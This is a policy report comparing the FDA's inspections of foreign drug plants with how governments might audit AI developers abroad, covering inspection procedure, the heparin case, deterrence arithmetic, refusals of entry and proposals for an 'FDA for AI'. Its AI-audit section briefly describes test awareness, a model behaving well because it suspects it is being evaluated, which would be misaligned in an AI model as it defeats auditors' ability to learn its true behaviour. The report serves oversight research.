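# FDA inspections of foreign drug plants as a precedent for auditing AI developers abroad

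## How the FDA inspects drug plants abroad, and what an AI audit examines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines sold in the United States. It approves new drugs and inspects the factories that make them, wherever they are. Plants in India must follow the same American rules as plants in New Jersey. More than half of the plants are now abroad, so FDA inspectors do much of their work on other countries' territory. A government that wanted to check the safety practices of a foreign company training advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models would be in much the same position, and the FDA has decades of experience with it.

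### Good manufacturing practice

Inspectors check whether a plant follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required methods, controls and records for making drugs. They spend little time testing pills. The rules cover raw materials, equipment, written procedures, staff training, laboratories and the investigation of anything that goes wrong. A manufacturer may choose how to meet them, but its methods must be up to date, so equipment that was first-rate 20 years ago may fall short today.

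FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains why the agency regulates the manufacturing process. A manufacturer might test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Nobody tests the whole batch, because testing uses up the tablets. A sample that small can easily miss a fault that affects only some of the batch, so the plant has to build quality in at every step.

A drug made in breach of GMP is "adulterated" under US law even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The FDA usually advises patients to keep taking medicines from a plant that has breached GMP, because stopping could harm them more. Inspectors directly assess how a factory runs, so their findings are only indirect evidence about the drugs it makes.

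### Why inspectors come

The FDA conducts a preapproval inspection before it approves a new brand-name or generic drug. Inspectors compare the data in the company's application with the records at the plant to see whether the data are genuine. They also judge whether the plant can make the product as described. The agency may skip the visit if the plant has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product.

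Once a drug is on the market, the plant is subject to routine surveillance inspections. These concentrate on systems that serve many products, such as the laboratory, the packaging line and the quality control unit. A for-cause inspection follows a specific sign of trouble: a complaint from a patient or doctor, a problem the manufacturer reported, or an earlier violation.

The FDA does not inspect most plants in any given year. Its staff keep a catalogue of plants, rank them with a model that estimates the risk to public health, and inspect as many of the high-ranking ones as staffing allows. In fiscal 2019 the catalogue held about 4,200 plants, and the agency carried out about 1,700 inspections of all kinds. Ivy Sweeney, a deputy director in the FDA's inspectorate, told a conference that the agency has not managed to make surveillance visits every two years and that "there is less predictability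 about when we will come" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*).

### The course of a visit

The inspectors, whom the FDA calls investigators, arrive during working hours and ask for the most responsible person on site. They show their credentials and hand over a Form 482, the formal notice of inspection, though foreign plants have usually had weeks of warning. They then walk the production floor, watch the work, read procedures and records, and meet the managers each day to discuss their findings.

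At the end of the visit, the inspectors list on a Form 483 any conditions they saw that in their judgment may break the law. The FDA instructs them to write down only what they saw, and they read each observation aloud to the plant's management. The form does not determine whether the company broke the law, and the company does not have to reply, though most have good reason to. In draft guidance, the FDA (2026) recommends replying within 15 business days and warns that it will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a later reply. The reply should trace each problem to its root cause, assess the risk from drugs already shipped and set dates for the repairs. An executive with the authority to carry out those promises should sign it.

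Back at the office, the inspectors write a longer establishment inspection report, which sets out the evidence behind each observation. FDA staff weigh this report together with the company's reply and put the inspection in one of three classes:

- *No action indicated*: the inspectors found no deficiencies, or insignificant ones.
- *Voluntary action indicated*: they found deficiencies, but the FDA leaves the plant to correct them.
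- *Official action indicated (OAI)*: they found deficiencies serious enough to warrant regulatory action.

Only the last of these counts as failing. FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* explains that the agency may then withhold approval of any pending drug application that names the plant. It can also send a public warning letter, ask for a recall, or issue an import alert, which lets border staff detain the plant's products. A plant generally loses the OAI classification only after inspectors return and verify the repairs. The agency aims to send the classification within 90 days of the end of the inspection, and met that target 86% of the time in fiscal 2024.

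The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 covers 1,309 surveillance and for-cause inspections, 61 of them by partner regulators abroad. No action was indicated in 22%, voluntary action in 60% and official action in 18%. The first two outcomes count as acceptable, so the acceptable share was 82%, below the "more than 90%" on the FDA's web page about inspections. The share that led to official action depends heavily on which plants the inspectors visit. It was 13% in fiscal 2019 and 30% in fiscal 2021, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between those years, the pandemic stopped most routine visits, and a larger share of the remaining inspections were for cause.

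The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. In fiscal 2025, 8% of inspections in China ended in OAI, against 21.6% in the United States, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese factories are cleaner. For-cause inspections, which find more problems, are rarer in China. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, which combines drugs and medical devices, lists 7 among 218 inspections in China and 260 among 2,740 in the United States. American plants also rarely know in advance that an inspector is coming.

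### Where the plants are

GAO found that in September 2023, 58% of the establishments registered to make drugs for the American market were overseas. Nearly 40% of those overseas establishments were in India and China. The table gives GAO's figures for the number of plants subject to inspection in January 2024 and the number of inspections in the last full year before the pandemic and in fiscal 2023.

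| Country | Plants, January 2024 | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Inspections, fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 444 |
| India | 592 | 305 | 212 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 90 |
| Germany | 195 | 69 | 20 |
| Canada | 130 | 70 | 33 |
| Japan | 124 | 51 | 32 |
| Switzerland | 77 | 29 | 37 |
| All other countries | 1,158 | 286 | 197 |
| Total | 4,743 | 1,671 | 1,065 |

German plants are still checked despite Germany's low numbers. Since 2017, an agreement with Germany has let the FDA use the German regulator's inspection reports in place of its own visits. The FDA has no such agreement with India or China.

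The share of drug plants that are abroad depends on whether the count includes makers of medical gases such as oxygen. The FDA's catalogue for fiscal 2025 lists 5,953 sites, 57% of them in the United States. The total includes 1,704 medical gas sites, nearly all of them American. Without those, about 60% of the sites are foreign.

In *Drug Safety*, Denigan-Macauley (2020) told the Senate that in 2019 the FDA knew where the plants were but not how much each one made for American patients. Congress has since required companies to report their output every year, but many report late. In October 2025 the FDA wrote to 9,571 registrants that had not yet filed their figures for 2024.

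### Contaminated heparin and the growth of the overseas programme

For a long time the FDA inspected few foreign plants. In a 2008 report, GAO estimated that the FDA inspected 8% of the foreign plants subject to inspection, according to Denigan-Macauley, a director at GAO. The heparin disaster happened the same year.

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals give it to patients before heart surgery and kidney dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and China, with its thousands of small pig farms and workshops, is the main source of the raw material. In January 2008 the FDA began to receive reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. The reactions were traced to heparin from the American company Baxter, and then to the plant in China that made its active ingredient, Changzhou SPL. A substance called oversulfated chondroitin sulfate had got into the heparin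 somewhere along the supply chain. It imitates heparin's effect on the blood, and the standard purity tests of the time did not detect it. It cost about $20 a kilogram to make, against $2,000 for crude heparin, so FDA investigators suspected fraud. They never found the source. China refused to let them conduct a criminal investigation and denied that the contamination had happened there.

The usual death toll, at least 81, comes from the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008). It counts deaths associated with contaminated heparin, but the cause of each death is much less certain. According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), the FDA reviewed 94 reports of deaths among patients who had received heparin and judged three "probable or likely" to be linked with the drug. It could not tell whether even those three patients had received a contaminated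 batch. Only 13 of the reports gave a lot number, and many of the patients had already been very ill. Still, the rise in reported deaths shows that something had gone wrong. The FDA's database has 54 reports of deaths among heparin patients in February 2008, against 9 a year earlier.

The FDA had never inspected Changzhou SPL. When Baxter applied in 2004 to buy its ingredient there, an FDA employee requesting an inspection picked the wrong name, "Changzhou Pharmaceutical", from a menu on his screen. He had entered the correct identification numbers, but the software did not flag that they didn't match the name. Inspectors had visited that other factory in 2002 to look at how it made a simple diuretic and an antibiotic. The official in charge decided no visit was necessary.

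The staff of the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations conceded that a visit in 2004 would not have caught a contaminant that entered the supply at least two years later. It might well have caught other problems. When FDA inspectors finally went in February 2008, they found that the plant could not show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate way of vetting its suppliers of crude heparin. Baxter's auditors had visited the same plant five months before and come to a far more favourable view. They closed out the problems they had noted within days of the FDA's visit. The staff concluded that either the auditors were not up to the job or the plant had deteriorated remarkably fast.

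The FDA's follow-up was also flawed. Two Chinese firms that pooled crude heparin from the workshops refused to give inspectors full access, and one kept its laboratory and records closed. The agency still classified both inspections as "no action indicated", according to GAO, so anyone who saw only the classification would have thought the firms had passed.

The overseas programme then grew quickly. The FDA opened an office in China in November 2008, with posts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and also opened offices in India, Europe and Latin America, though it has struggled to staff them. The share of foreign plants inspected had risen to 11% by GAO's 2010 report and to 21% by its 2016 report. In fiscal 2015 the agency carried out more inspections abroad than at home for the first time. Even so, GAO's *Drug Safety* (2016) reported that almost 1,000 of about 3,000 foreign plants, or 33%,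 had no inspection history, down from 64% in 2010.

The pandemic undid part of this, cutting foreign inspections from 977 in fiscal 2019 to 59 in fiscal 2021. They had recovered only to 621 by fiscal 2023. The FDA now makes more surveillance and for-cause inspections at home than abroad again, with 702 in the United States and 546 in other countries in fiscal 2025.

### What an AI audit can examine

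An AI audit is an outside check of a developer's models, records and safety practices against a stated standard. The developer, or "AI lab", is the company or institute that trains the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, inside a computer program until it does well at tasks such as writing text or code. The weights determine how the model behaves, and after training they are a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep them secret and sell access through a website or an interface that other companies' software can call.

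An auditor can learn a good deal through that public interface alone by running evaluations, which are structured tests with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation might measure whether a model can find exploitable flaws in software, or whether it will help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The auditor may need only a customer account, and can work from another continent. But a customer sees only the product on sale. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from its training or from a separate filter the developer placed in front of it, and either may hide an ability that a determined user could bring out. The model may also have test awareness, which means it recognizes or suspects that it is being evaluated. If it behaves well for that reason, the auditor learns little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

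Access to the model's internals avoids some of these problems. An auditor with the weights, or with a supervised connection to the developer's computers, can test the model without its filters. They can also retrain it briefly to see whether a suppressed ability returns, or study its internal activity as it works, though researchers so far understand that activity only in part. Developers are wary of granting such access because the weights are among their most valuable property and a leaked copy cannot be recovered. Open-weight models don't present this difficulty, since anyone can download and examine the files without asking the developer.

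But an auditor cannot tell from the files how the developer made them. That requires training and test records that show which data went into the model, what changed between versions, what the company found in its own evaluations, and what the staff did about it. The developer chooses which test results to publish, so an auditor who can see all the results and talk to the people who ran the tests may find the ones that went badly.

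Records matter most for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, often before release and sometimes without any release. Employees may use such a model to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. Outsiders cannot reach it through a public interface, so an auditor has to see the company's logs or question its staff to find out what the model was allowed to do and who was monitoring it.

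Security is a separate subject. It is more familiar because banks and the military have paid outsiders to check their security for years. The auditor asks who could steal or tamper with the weights, looks at which employees and programs have access to them, and may try to break in.

Finally, an AI audit examines the developer's safety framework, a written policy that names the abilities the developer would consider dangerous in a model, the evaluations it will run to look for them, and the safeguards it will put in place if they appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. An auditor can compare the framework with what the company did, much as an FDA inspector compares a plant's work with its written procedures. But the inspector also checks the plant against GMP, which the manufacturer did not write. If the only standard for an AI audit is the developer's own framework,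 a company with a weak framework can pass the audit by following it.

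## The argument from drug plants to AI developers

A government that is not content with developers' own frameworks has to write a standard itself, and then has to make it hold for companies outside its territory. The case for learning from the FDA has five steps:

1. A country sets a minimum standard of safety for a product.
2. Producers who skip the required work save money.
3. The standard binds foreign producers only as far as someone enforces it abroad.
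4. The FDA's experience shows how enforcement abroad fails and how an agency can repair it.
5. AI developers abroad pose the same problem.

GMP is the minimum standard for drugs, but the United States has no federal equivalent for AI. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. California and New York have passed transparency laws, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers insufficient. For the United States, the argument therefore concerns what would happen to a binding standard if the country adopted one.

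A drug maker can save money by employing fewer laboratory staff, putting off repairs or shipping a batch it should have thrown away. A badly made tablet looks like a good one, so buyers rarely notice, and the careless plant can undercut its competitors. The suspected heparin fraud was an extreme example.

An AI developer that skips safety work saves staff and computing power, but mainly it saves time, because testing delays its release while competitors are already selling. The White House evidently takes such delays seriously. In May 2026 Trump pulled a draft of his order hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The version he signed in June cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30.

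The third step is too strong, because foreign standards can rise without American inspectors. European countries long approved drugs on weaker evidence than the United States did, but Europe moved towards the American approach rather than the reverse (Carpenter and Ezell 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). A foreign government can also do the enforcing, as Germany's does for the FDA. Outside enforcement matters most where the home government has no similar standard or won't share what it finds.

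The step from drug plants to AI developers is the most doubtful. Contaminated medicine injures the patients who take it, and border staff can stop the next shipment. But a criminal could use a model released in one country to attack computers in another where nobody had bought it. Carpenter and Ezell expect common international rules to matter far more for AI than for medicines, because the risks can spread widely. They also warn that countries whose rules are undemanding and cheap to comply with may attract laboratories and data centres. Both points strengthen the case for checking developers abroad, but they also make the FDA's main penalty, blocking imports, less effective for AI, since keeping a dangerous model out of the American market would not keep Americans safe from it.

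### When it pays a firm to comply

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice. People offend when the gain outweighs the punishment they can expect, allowing for the chance that nobody catches them. For a firm that cares only about money, this gives a simple condition. The firm complies when

c < q × d × L

Here c is the yearly saving from violating the standard, q is the chance of an inspection in a given year, d is the chance that an inspection finds the violation, and L is what the firm loses if the violation is found. The product of q, d and L is the expected yearly loss from violating.

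A hypothetical plant saves $2 million a year by skimping on GMP. Inspectors come once every three years on average and find the violation 60% of the time. If they find it, the plant loses $20 million in repairs and American sales. The expected loss is $4 million a year, twice the saving, so the plant complies.

The FDA's system has been weak abroad at each of these points. Advance warning gives a plant time to hide problems, a shortage of inspectors makes visits less frequent, and exemptions from import alerts let some products through. The table adds these weaknesses one at a time, using invented figures throughout.

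| Situation | q | d | L | Expected yearly loss | Does the plant comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/3 | 0.6 | $20m | $4m | Yes |
| Notice halves d | 1/3 | 0.3 | $20m | $2m | No better off complying |
| Understaffing also cuts q | 1/5 | 0.3 | $20m | $1.2m | No |
| Exemptions also halve L | 1/5 | 0.3 | $10m | $0.6m | No |

At the starting point, inspectors take an average of five years to catch a plant that cheats. The plant saves $10 million in that time and loses $20 million when it is caught. In the last row, inspectors take an average of almost 17 years, so the plant saves about $33 million before it loses $10 million.

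Because the terms multiply, fixing only one may not change the plant's behaviour. Abolishing notice alone would double the expected loss to $1.2 million. Ending the exemptions alone would also raise it to $1.2 million, and hiring the missing inspectors alone would raise it to $1 million. The plant would still cheat in each case. With these figures, the cheapest reform that works is to end both notice and the exemptions, which raises the expected loss to $2.4 million. Other figures would favour other combinations, but a reformer should look at all three terms before expecting much from a change to one.

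Becker's reasoning also suggests that a regulator could save on inspectors by visiting rarely and punishing severely. A drug regulator can't take this very far, because shutting out a plant may leave patients without a medicine. For AI, the problem may be that L, the loss from a penalty, is already small. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak observe that rich technology companies often treat regulatory fines as a budget item.

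The condition leaves out reputation. A plant that fails publicly may lose customers in countries where the FDA has no power, so some firms will comply even when inspections are rare. It also leaves out honest error. A manager who doesn't know that a filter leaks isn't weighing gains against losses, so a heavier penalty won't make him find the leak, but an inspector might find it. Finally, it leaves out firms that lack the equipment or trained chemists to comply. If the alternative is to close, they may keep operating and hope not to be caught. Honest error probably matters more for AI than for drugs, since a developer can test a model in good faith and still miss a dangerous ability.

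### Equal enforcement for foreign and American drug plants

Until 2012, US law required the FDA to inspect every American drug plant at least once every two years but set no interval for foreign plants. American manufacturers therefore had to plan for regular inspections, while many of their foreign competitors could expect to go years without one.

The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of July 2012 put all plants on one risk-based inspection schedule. The schedule takes account of each plant's compliance history, its recalls, the dangers of the drugs it makes and whether it has been inspected in the past four years.

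The same law made generic drug manufacturers help pay for their own regulation, as brand-name companies had done since 1992. The generic manufacturers agreed to pay $299 million a year for five years, adjusted for inflation, through fees on applications and plants. Foreign plants paid $15,000 a year more than American ones because inspecting them costs more.

The generic makers had practical reasons to accept the deal. The FDA had a backlog of more than 2,500 applications for generic drugs, and a typical review took about two and a half years. The agency promised review deadlines in return for the money. Companies that already underwent regular inspections also wanted their competitors to face them, and the FDA set a goal of inspecting foreign and American generic plants equally often by fiscal 2017. Heather Bresch, an executive at the American generic maker Mylan, campaigned for the deal.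 Mylan had its own plants in India, so it was not simply trying to keep imports out.

The foreign share of inspections rose, but the fees don't account for all of the increase, because it began after the heparin deaths in 2008.

An AI regulator would have a harder time striking this bargain. Generic drug makers paid fees because they were waiting for approvals, and American AI developers need no approval to release a model. They might still pay to have foreign competitors audited, but only if the auditors could get access to those companies. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) recommends mandatory industry fees to keep an AI regulator independent. The AI Now Institute accepts that fees give the FDA enough staff for its reviews, but objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees.

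Congress's 2012 reforms put foreign and American plants on the same inspection schedule, but foreign plants still got advance warning of inspections and American ones usually did not. In Becker's terms, the reforms raised q abroad but left d unchanged. In May 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, called the difference in warning a "double standard" and promised more surprise inspections abroad. The FDA also planned to clarify its rules so that inspectors would refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect.

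In support, the FDA reported that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with the advance warning. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, far more than the agency makes of drug plants alone, and the fiscal 2025 results for drug plants in China suggest the opposite. Makary's complaint about fairness holds in either case.

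### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

People who want an FDA for AI usually have drug approval in mind. They want a regulator to examine a model before its release, and few of them discuss factory inspections.

Before ChatGPT existed, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" because many algorithms, like complex drugs, work in ways that are hard to understand. He hoped a regulator could act before AI caused disasters like those that led to the FDA's powers. The idea reached a wider audience in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like regime for AI at a Senate hearing. He wanted the regulator to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an agency to license the most capable systems and for independent audits.

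Stein and Dunlop developed the comparison for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, after interviewing 20 experts. They compared general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and judged that the models were at least as complex and that their risks could be as severe. They recommended that developers prove a model's safety before release and that outside auditors take part in the review. They also wrote that the FDA can inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems "at will". This overstates the agency's practice in India and China, where it usually announces inspections in advance.

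The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, neither supports nor rejects a new agency. It attributes the FDA's strength to its control over entry to the market. A company cannot sell a new drug without approval, so it has a strong incentive to produce the evidence the agency wants. The institute sees no comparable control for AI, and judges the FDA much less effective once a drug is on sale. It also doubts that drug-style approval suits general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Its memo on the workshop behind the report suggests financial regulation as a better guide for such models, though the participants did not agree on everything.

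This low opinion of the FDA's powers after approval is a problem for anyone who wants to copy its surveillance inspections. But the federal government has started with inspections before. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the 1906 law let it inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. Congress gave it a veto over new drugs only decades later. A country could also begin by inspecting AI developers and decide whether to require approval once it knew more.

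Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and his co-author Carson Ezell ask what makes drug approval work. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The tests matter because the regulator can refuse approval. That power also encourages good behaviour later, because drug companies make much of their money from new products and will need the regulator's approval again. In the deterrence condition, those future approvals are part of L.

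Such a system depends on several facts about medicines. A drug is a definite product, and its maker is known. Researchers know many of the harms it can cause, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, doctors and patients. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits this description badly. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Some of the worst harms have never happened, so nobody has data on their frequency. A developer may run tests and never report them.

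They consider the most serious obstacles to be enforcing the rules and measuring catastrophic risks that have no established indicators. They leave open the possibility of approval, since better tests and lighter forms of regulation could prepare the way for it. They also do not present the FDA as a model of strict enforcement, citing a study of drugs approved in 2008 which found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

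Libertarian critics Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson reject the goal itself, warning that licensing powerful AI systems would cause technological stagnation and end the United States' lead. In May 2026, however, Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, talked of releasing future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

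The order that Trump signed four weeks later took the opposite approach. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly rejected the label "FDA for AI" the same day, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

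The scheme may be less voluntary in practice than the text suggests. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreigners from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it shut the models down until officials relented. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that this was licensing in disguise, and perhaps worse than an FDA, because the government had published no standard and offered no appeal. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, also opposes FDA-style approval, but his objection to the missing standard is fair, since an FDA inspector can cite the rule a plant has broken. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework implementing the order was still unpublished in October.

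Amodei also mentions drugs as a comparison, but he would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing. In July the US administration was considering an independent body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, backed an FDA-style approval system in October, according to Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

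Foreign developers get little attention in this literature. Stein and Dunlop expressly set international questions aside. Carpenter and Ezell call for common minimum rules and international monitoring, but do not discuss how the FDA inspects plants abroad. Just Security published the plainest statement of the problem, which is that a voluntary scheme cannot restrain a reckless developer or one controlled by a foreign adversary. The author, who works for an advocate of FDA-style review, wants the scheme made mandatory but does not explain how Americans would enforce it against a developer in Beijing.

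American officials have not filled the gap. The framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said "China doesn't care about that." The administration has considered separate restrictions on Chinese models, but limiting who could use a model in the United States would not let an auditor see how its developer trained or tested it.

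None of these proposals appears to draw on the FDA's inspections of foreign plants, so this report has to compare two separate records, the FDA's decades of work abroad and the much shorter history of AI audits.

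## Gaining entry to a site in another country

If a plant manager in New Jersey turns FDA inspectors away, the agency can get a warrant from an American court and send them back. An American warrant has no legal force in India or China. International law bars a state from enforcing its laws on another's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Abroad, the FDA therefore needs consent from both the plant and the government that issues the inspectors' visas. It can make refusal expensive for the plant, but it has much less influence over the government.

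### The cost of turning inspectors away

The FDA's legal right of entry is broad. The U.S. Code's *Inspection* section authorises its staff to enter any drug factory at reasonable times once they have shown credentials and a written notice. Refusing them entry is a prohibited act, but American prosecutors can do little to a manager who never visits the United States. In 2011 GAO told Congress that the FDA "faces limits on its ability to require foreign establishments" to admit inspectors. The two Chinese heparin firms that withheld full access in 2008 received no penalty in their classification.

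Congress addressed refusals of entry in the 2012 law that put foreign and American plants on one inspection schedule. Section 707 added paragraph 501(j) to the main drug statute. A drug now counts as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant that made it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains how the agency interprets those words. Because the refusal is itself a violation, the FDA does not have to show that anything is wrong with the drug, which would be hard to do without entering the plant.

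The import rules turn this violation into lost sales. Under the U.S. Code's *Imports and exports* section, officials must refuse to admit a drug if "it appears from the examination of such samples or otherwise" that the drug is adulterated. This standard is much easier to meet than proof, and the words "or otherwise" mean that nobody has to test the shipment. An unanswered letter can be enough. The importer may offer evidence in the drug's defence. If officials refuse the shipment, the importer normally has 90 days to export it before they destroy it. Under an import alert, officials apply the same reasoning to everything a listed firm ships.

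The 2012 law also let the FDA demand records remotely, which requires no visa. Under the U.S. Code, a plant must send, at its own expense, any records that inspectors could examine on site if the agency requests them "in advance of or in lieu of an inspection". Before the pandemic, the FDA used this power sparingly, for example to oversee 10 plants that it would not routinely visit because of travel warnings, according to GAO.

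A plant with something to hide has to decide whether to let the inspectors in. If r is what it would lose by refusing, and d and L are, as before, the chance that inspectors find the violation and the loss if they do, then it admits them when

r > d × L

The hypothetical plant from the deterrence example stood to lose $20 million. Suppose $15 million of this is American sales and $5 million is repairs. If the plant admits the inspectors, it can expect to lose 0.6 × $20 million, or $12 million. If it refuses, it loses the $15 million in sales, so it would let the inspectors in. A smaller exporter with the same repair bill but only $5 million in American sales would expect to lose $6 million by admitting the inspectors and $5 million by refusing, so it would refuse. A plant that sells nothing in the United States would lose nothing by refusing.

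The FDA's leverage over a foreign plant depends on how much the plant sells to Americans. Advance warning makes the plant more willing to consent to an inspection, because the inspection will find less.

### What counts as a refusal

A plant can refuse an inspection without locking inspectors out. The FDA guidance gives examples, some from past inspections and some that the agency expects to encounter. A company might leave inspectors in a conference room without documents, or send its staff home and say it is not manufacturing that day. It might stop production for the length of the visit, or ignore phone calls while employees are clearly working inside. Under the guidance, a plant also limits an inspection if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the spreadsheet so that inspectors cannot sort or search it.

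The FDA accepts reasonable excuses for delaying an inspection or limiting access. A plant that runs one production campaign a month may ask for a date when inspectors can watch it. A plant may also ask for time to translate records into English, and it may keep inspectors out of a sterile area until they have dressed for it. The guidance is not binding, and much depends on what the FDA considers reasonable.

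Some companies openly refuse inspection. The FDA planned to inspect the Shanghai Institute of Pharmaceutical Industry, a drug-testing facility, in late 2018, but the institute told the agency's China office in writing that it would not allow the inspection. *FDA Warns Chinese Drug Testing Facility for Refusing Inspection* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency applied section 501(j) in a warning letter in August 2019. Other companies admit inspectors but restrict what they can see. Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong, a maker of herbal and conventional medicines, limited access to its premises and records and restricted photography, according to *FDA warns Chinese drugmaker for refusing access during inspection* (Eglovitch, 2024).

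Ignoring a records request is easier still. In November 2026 the FDA's warnings to three Chinese makers of active ingredients became public, and two of the three had refused such requests, according to *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a similar warning to a company in Brazil.

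FDA's *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), a letter to a Chinese maker of over-the-counter drugs, shows how slowly the process can move. The company resumed shipments to the United States in July 2025. The FDA asked for its records on 20 January 2026 and again on 4 February. The company's American agent requested an extension to 5 March, but the FDA offered 17 February and got no reply. The agency sent a written request on 2 March, and the carrier confirmed delivery. On 3 June, four and a half months after its first request and almost a year after shipments resumed, the FDA put all the company's drugs on import alert. It admitted that it had "no indication of the level of quality assurance" at the plant.

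Sending the FDA the records it requests doesn't guarantee a company a better outcome than refusing. Tianjin Kilo Pharmaceutical sent the records that the FDA requested in July 2025, and the agency found serious breaches of good manufacturing practice in them. It issued its warning, *Tianjin Kilo Pharmaceutical Sci Tech Co., Ltd* (2026), 13 months after the request. A company with damning records may reasonably conclude that ignoring a request will be punished no more heavily than answering it. The penalty for refusing therefore has to be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst violation an inspector might find.

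Published refusals look rare compared with the hundreds of inspections the FDA conducts abroad each year. Most foreign manufacturers evidently want to keep their American customers.

Even a cooperative plant may withhold financial data, prices, most sales and personnel records, and certain research data, because the inspection power does not cover them. These exclusions make sense for a factory, where inspectors mainly need production and laboratory records. An AI audit depends on research records, so a legislature that copied the drug statute for AI would have to drop the exclusion for research data.

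### Visas and secrecy laws

The host government can stop an inspection that the plant would have accepted. In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot programme of unannounced inspections in India and China. By May 2024 it had started 114 pilot inspections in India and 28 in China, including preannounced ones for comparison. India has only about a fifth more plants than China, so the number of plants explains little of the gap. FDA officials told GAO that pandemic travel restrictions, a new visa process, and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security had slowed the work in China. Staffing needs also limited the pilot, partly because the agency sent inspectors to unannounced visits in pairs for their safety.

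GAO does not name the Chinese laws, but two could worry an inspector. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers the acquisition of documents and data relating to "national security and interests", a phrase the authorities can read broadly. Inspectors spend much of their time copying documents. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A plant might cite it when the FDA requests records, although the Yangzhou company gave no reason.

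FDA staff told their managers that they feared arbitrary enforcement of China's security laws, and in April 2024 the US State Department was advising Americans to avoid travel to China. But China did not close its plants to the FDA. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that the agency made more unannounced inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than in the year before.

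Section 501(j) is little help when a government keeps inspectors out. It applies when the "owner, operator, or agent" of a plant obstructs an inspection, and a ministry that withholds a visa is none of these. On that wording, a plant that is willing to admit the inspectors has not obstructed them. The FDA can still demand the plant's records or delay new applications that name it. China also has a commercial reason to issue the visas, because its drug makers want to export to the United States. It might not do the same for auditors of an AI developer whose work it considered important to its security.

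### Finding the sites

The FDA can only ask to enter a plant it knows about. Foreign plants that make drugs for Americans must register with the FDA, and import law requires the agency to give border officials a list of registered plants. The officials can then pick out goods from unregistered plants for sampling.

The register was unreliable for years. In 2008 GAO found that the FDA did not know how many foreign plants were subject to inspection and did not routinely check whether a registered plant made drugs for the American market. At its inspection rate then, the agency would have needed more than 13 years to visit every plant on its list once. It later introduced checks on registrations and, according to GAO, began issuing import alerts against plants that failed to register properly.

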